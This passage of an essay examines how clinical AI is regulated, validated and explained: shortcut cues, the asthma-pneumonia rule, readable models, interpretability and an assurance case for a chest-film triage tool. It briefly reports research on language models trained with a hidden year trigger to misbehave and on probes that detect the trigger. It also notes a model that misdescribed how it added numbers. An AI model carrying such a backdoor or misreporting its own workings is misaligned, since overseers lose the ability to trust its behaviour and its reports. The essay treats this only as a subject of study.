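|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | Recommendation, still in draft in July 2026 | Yes, including by site and equipment | Yes, in detail | Yes, with testing of explanation tools | Design and training |
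| FDA guidance on change control plans | Recommendation, final | Yes, for each planned change | Yes, for retraining and testing | Information about updates | No |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Recommendation, final, on how to meet a legal test | Summary of validation | Summary of the data | Yes, the basis of each recommendation | General method, with the logic as an optional detail |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Yes | Through the clinical evaluation | Instructions for use | Principles of operation, with no specific test for AI |
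| EU AI Act | Binding on medical devices from August 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes | General logic and design choices |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations | Binding | Yes | Through the clinical evaluation | Instructions for use | No specific test for AI |
| IMDRF principles | Recommendation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting checklist | Yes, including key subgroups | Yes | No | Access to the model, but no test of its mechanism |
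| PROBAST+AI | Appraisal tool | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| STARD-AI | Reporting checklist | Yes | Yes | No | Description of the AI system |

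## Whether clinical assurance needs knowledge of the mechanism

None of the laws, guidance documents and checklists for clinical AI requires a company to show which algorithm its model has learned. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether any of them should. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls the two main positions the Validation View and the Explanation View. Under the Validation View, a model that has proved accurate and reliable in proper clinical tests may need no explanation, while under the Explanation View, good test results are not enough.

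The question is difficult partly because "explainability" has several meanings. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* gives a common definition, under which users should be able to understand either why a model makes its predictions or "how model parameters capture underlying biological mechanisms". A doctor can find a model's stated reasons clear even though the model worked in some other way. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the schoolbook method of addition when it had used a different one. Researchers could trace a network's computation in detail without producing anything a doctor could use. Assurance, meaning well-founded confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, is a separate goal from both kinds of explanation.

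### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge AI by the same standard as drugs. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes this as an argument from consistency. The argument is that if a drug needs only good evidence that it helps patients, it is a double standard to demand an explanation of how a model works. London sets a high standard for that evidence, asking for randomised trials that measure patients' health as well as the model's accuracy.

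The argument has some historical support. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because of a plausible theory about how the cancer spread. Trials later showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Insisting on an explanation can also do harm if it leads a hospital to choose a less accurate model. If a readable model finds 90% of cancers and an opaque one finds 94%, the readable one misses 40 more of every 1,000 cancers.

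Durán and Jongsma (2021) reach a similar view by considering how scientists come to trust computer simulations. According to Grote, they would base a doctor's confidence in a model on four kinds of evidence: validation, robustness tests, the model's record in use, and expert knowledge. Grote thinks this is promising but too vague to apply. Durán and Jongsma's formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a very poor one would count as reliable.

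The vagueness matters because a model that relies on a shortcut can pass a general robustness test. The four conditions could support a strong case if experts chose tests that check for particular shortcuts, for example by swapping the side markers on chest films.

### What a trial randomises

A drug trial can test whether a drug works without knowledge of its mechanism because the patients who get the drug are chosen at random. The groups then differ only by chance in age, severity of illness and every other factor, known or unknown. If clearly more of the treated patients recover, the drug is the likely reason.

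A diagnostic test set has no such protection. Suppose that a portable machine that leaves a mark took 80% of the films with pneumonia and 20% of the other films. Splitting the films at random does not randomise which patients' films have the mark, so the training set and the test set will both have roughly these percentages. A model that detects only the mark will be right on about 80% of the films in either set.

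A tester can fix this by adding or removing the mark at random on digital films, so that about half of the films with pneumonia have it and so do about half of the others. The model that detects only the mark will then be right about half the time. This experiment is much closer to a drug trial than an ordinary test set is, but it tests only the cue the tester chose to randomise.

The trials London wants would randomise whether doctors use the tool, and so would show whether it helped patients at the participating hospitals, whatever it detects. Grote objects that the result may not hold elsewhere. A model's performance can drop even at another hospital in the same city, whereas people often assume that drug effects carry over from trials to ordinary practice, though he notes that philosophers dispute how far. His example is a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during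 development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs ungradable.

The difference is real, because patients' biology usually varies less between hospitals than cameras, markers and referral habits do. But the example doesn't show that anyone needed to know the mechanism. A trial in Thailand revealed how dark the rooms there were, which no analysis of the network could have done.

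### Explanations added afterwards

Many developers try to meet the demand for explanation by adding a heatmap or a list of influential factors to an existing model. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that such methods offer false hope for decisions about individual patients, and that rigorous validation is a more direct way to make a model safe. According to Grote, Babic and colleagues similarly advised health professionals that year to be wary of these explanations and to concentrate on whether a model is safe and effective.

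*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help users understand what a model does, improve the accuracy of doctors and models working together, and help doctors justify their decisions. Trials could test these claims about use, but in 2023 Grote knew of no study that had done so with medical professionals in realistic clinical settings. An approximate explanation is weaker evidence for assurance, because it may leave out the part of the model's behaviour that depends on a shortcut.

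### The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death

A third position is to use models that people can read. The best-known case for it comes from a project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each factor a weight. But a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

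The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A tool that used the rule to send such patients home would deprive them of the care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, though nobody could read it from the weights. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma rule too, but they could see the weight and change it.

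Caruana and colleagues later tested whether a readable model could be as accurate as an opaque one, using another of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 recorded features. Their model adds a score for each feature to a score for each of ten pairs of features:

total = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

β₀ is a constant, and a final step converts the total into a probability of death. Each fⱼ is a graph showing how the risk score changes with one feature, and each fⱼₖ is a coloured map showing how it changes with a pair of features. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that are much harder to read. The earlier neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model lost little accuracy, if any.

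The model had again learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. A user can delete the model's term for any of these factors or redraw its graph.

The asthma rule was also true of the held-out patients, so accuracy on them could not have exposed it. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that learning such rules raises a model's test score, so correcting them will probably lower it. He adds that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The insurer presumably wants to predict patients' outcomes under their usual care, which are what the data record.

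Someone who puts reliability first can therefore reply that the project asked the wrong question. It needed to know who would die without hospital care, but its data described patients who had received that care. Asking how the hospitals had treated these patients might have revealed the problem without anyone inspecting a model, and a trial of the tool would have tested the actual decision.

But a trial could miss the problem too. Suppose 5% of the patients have asthma, and the tool raises their death rate from 5% to 20% by sending them home. If it lowers everyone else's death rate by one percentage point, the overall rate falls by 0.2 points, and the tool looks beneficial in the trial. The harm appears only if someone analyses patients with asthma separately, and a readable model gives them a reason to.

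Readability has limits even here. Caruana and colleagues could spot the rule because asthma was a recorded feature and they knew enough medicine to doubt the rule. Repairing the model involves some guesswork, since deleting the asthma term treats asthma as harmless, and the data probably include few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. Grote also cites research in which users struggled to spot errors even in quite simple readable models because they had too much information to take in.

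### Readable models for images

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues for readable models in all consequential decisions, including in criminal justice. According to Grote, she thinks that explanations added afterwards often misdescribe the model and denies that readable models have to be less accurate. The pneumonia results support her view on accuracy when the inputs are named features such as asthma or age. But an X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million inputs, and a doctor would learn nothing from a graph of how the risk changes with the brightness of one pixel.

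Grote doubts that simple models such as decision trees can match deep networks on such tasks. He defends a moderate form of readability, in which some parts of a deep network are readable. One design, BagNet, scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the scores. A map of the scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed, so a side marker that raised the total would be easy to spot. But like a heatmap, this map couldn't separate the effect of a chest drain from that of trapped air in the same patch.

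Grote's main example is a network by Barnett and colleagues (2021) that predicts whether a lump on a mammogram is malignant. Radiologists outlined the edges of lumps on some of the training images, and training penalised the network for using irrelevant areas. The network compares each new lump with typical examples it has learned and shows the comparison to the doctor. Its AUC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for the radiologists. Grote calls this close, but it means that the network ranks a harmless lump above a malignant one in about 16% of pairs, compared with 9% for the radiologists. Grote adds that it is unclear how well an unconstrained network would have done, so we don't know how much performance, if any, was lost by making this one readable.

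He also acknowledges that the line between a built-in explanation and an added one is blurred. His preference for readable models is partly a value judgement. He would rather have a model that people understand reasonably well and that works steadily across hospitals than one that excels in some conditions and fails badly in others. He asks for more evidence on whether readable models are steadier, which is an empirical question.

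### Looking inside opaque models

Some developers have run experiments on clinical models that are not readable. Grote describes a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from patients' records. Its developers, Tomašev and colleagues (2019), set the weights of individual variables to zero to see how the prediction changed. This form of ablation shows which variables the network depends on, but not how it combines them. Grote considers it a useful check but not a guarantee, because there are so many variables and doctors often don't know whether a given one is causally related to the disease.

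Tracing the route from input to output inside an image model is harder. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits were developed on transformers. Researchers have done few large studies of circuits in modern convolutional networks, a common design for image models.

Some critics doubt that such work will ever be good enough to rely on. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and that nobody should expect to understand them part by part. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out almost everything, including the unusual cases in which failures are most likely. The essay also notes that a group at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for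 one task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. The essay favors studying patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach its author works on.

The argument about size is weaker for many clinical models. An image classifier with ten million weights takes up about 40 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a large language model. The argument about compression applies to complete explanations, but a hospital may only need to know whether one suspected cue affects the answer. Darade and Thorat answered that question for the D token without working out the rest of their networks' algorithm.

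Barez and colleagues are more hopeful than AI Frontiers but concede much of the criticism. They write that the link between understanding a model and making it safer is largely untested, and that AI agents built to audit other models gained no clear advantage from current tools for examining internals. In favour of such tools, they cite an experiment on the language models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to misbehave when the prompt gave a certain year. Linear probes detected whether the trigger was active with an AUC above 0.99. But researchers had planted that behaviour, and a shortcut that a model learns by itself may be harder to detect.

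Barez and colleagues think internal analysis is most needed to show that a model lacks some capability or to give guarantees beyond the tested inputs. Yet they warn that such results can create false confidence. If researchers have examined 30% of a model's computation and found no deceptive circuit, one may still exist in the other 70%. They recommend stating how much of the model an analysis covered and combining it with behavioural tests. They would generally let developers release a model that is not completely transparent if it meets well-defined practical thresholds, except for high-stakes uses, which would presumably include much of medicine.

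Internal analysis is therefore not mature enough to be the only evidence in an assurance case. It can still support a narrow claim within one, as long as other evidence supports the remaining claims.

### An assurance case for a triage tool

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a tool might flag chest films likely to show a pneumothorax (air around the lung) so that radiologists read them first. Suppose three hospitals that supplied none of the training films want to use it. The assurance case's main claim is that, at these hospitals, the tool flags at least 90% of films showing an untreated pneumothorax. Radiologists will still read every film the same day, so a miss delays the reading by hours.

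In a test on 400 such films, each from a different patient, the tool flags 380, or 95%. The lower 95% confidence bound is about 93%, which supports the claim. The result doesn't show what the tool detects, so the assurance case also has to address rival explanations.

| Possible shortcut | Evidence against it | What remains unknown | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker on films from portable machines, which the sickest patients have | Editing the marker changed none of 300 answers | Whether the tool uses other traces of the machine, such as contrast | Repeat the test whenever a hospital changes its machines |
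| A chest drain | None of the 400 patients had a drain, and the tool flagged only 2 of 50 films with a drain but no remaining pneumothorax | The true rate of such false alarms, which could be as high as 12% | Count false alarms among patients with drains |
| The hospital | The tool does about equally well within each hospital | Performance at other hospitals | Test again before using the tool anywhere else |
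| A cue that nobody suspects | The tool works at three hospitals that supplied no training films | Cues that all the hospitals share | Compare the tool's flags with the radiologists' reports |

For the marker test, the hospitals choose films that the tool has classified correctly and edit the marker so that it points to the wrong answer. This turns each film into a conflict case, and the tool follows the marker if it switches to the wrong answer. Suppose that it would do so on a share p of such films. The chance of seeing no switches in n independent films is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

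p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With no switches, the bound is 5.8% for 50 films and 1.0% for 300. One switch in 50 films would raise the bound from 5.8% to 9.1%.

These figures hold only if the films are independent. If the 50 films came from ten patients, and the tool treated all of a patient's films alike, there would be ten independent observations and the bound would be 26%.

Whether 6% is low enough depends on how often the marker and the disease conflict. If they conflict on 5% of a hospital's films, a tool that follows the marker on 6% of those will make about three extra mistakes per 1,000 films. If they conflict on half, it will make about 30. A hospital that plans to change how it uses its portable machines therefore has a good reason to pay for the larger test.

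Monitoring can reveal some of what remains unknown, but slowly. Suppose the three hospitals together see 20 untreated cases a month. At a 5% miss rate, the tool will miss about one a month, and if the rate doubles, it will miss about two. A single month with two misses is therefore weak evidence that the rate has doubled. Even after six months, the expected totals are only about 6 misses at the original rate and 12 at the doubled rate. The table therefore calls for a new test as soon as the machines change.

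### When an internal test is worth its cost

Testing the tool on the edited films already shows how much the marker affects its answers, so tracing how the network processes the marker would add little. Contrast is harder to test this way, because films from portable machines may differ in contrast across the whole image, and an editor can't easily change that without also changing how the lungs look.

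Activation patching could help if researchers replaced only the part of the activations that encodes the type of machine. They would need to show that the replacement leaves information about the lungs intact, which may be difficult because the sickest patients are the ones X-rayed on portable machines. If the answer changed, the researchers would know where in the network to attempt a repair. If it didn't, the network might still be using information about the machine that is encoded elsewhere.

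The hospitals could reasonably do without this test. Radiologists read every film the same day, so they will find the missed cases, and stratified evaluation by type of machine takes much less work. The test would also need repeating after each retraining. Certifying a complete circuit as well could take the company far more work, as He and colleagues found when they had to rule out every smaller circuit.

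An internal test would be much easier to justify if the hospitals wanted the tool to clear films as normal without a radiologist. Nobody would routinely check the cleared films, so a shortcut that caused misses could go unnoticed until patients came back sicker. Having radiologists read a random sample of cleared films would help, but if only one in 1,000 contained a missed pneumothorax, they would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. The test would be easier still to justify if the company planned to keep the same version in use for years.
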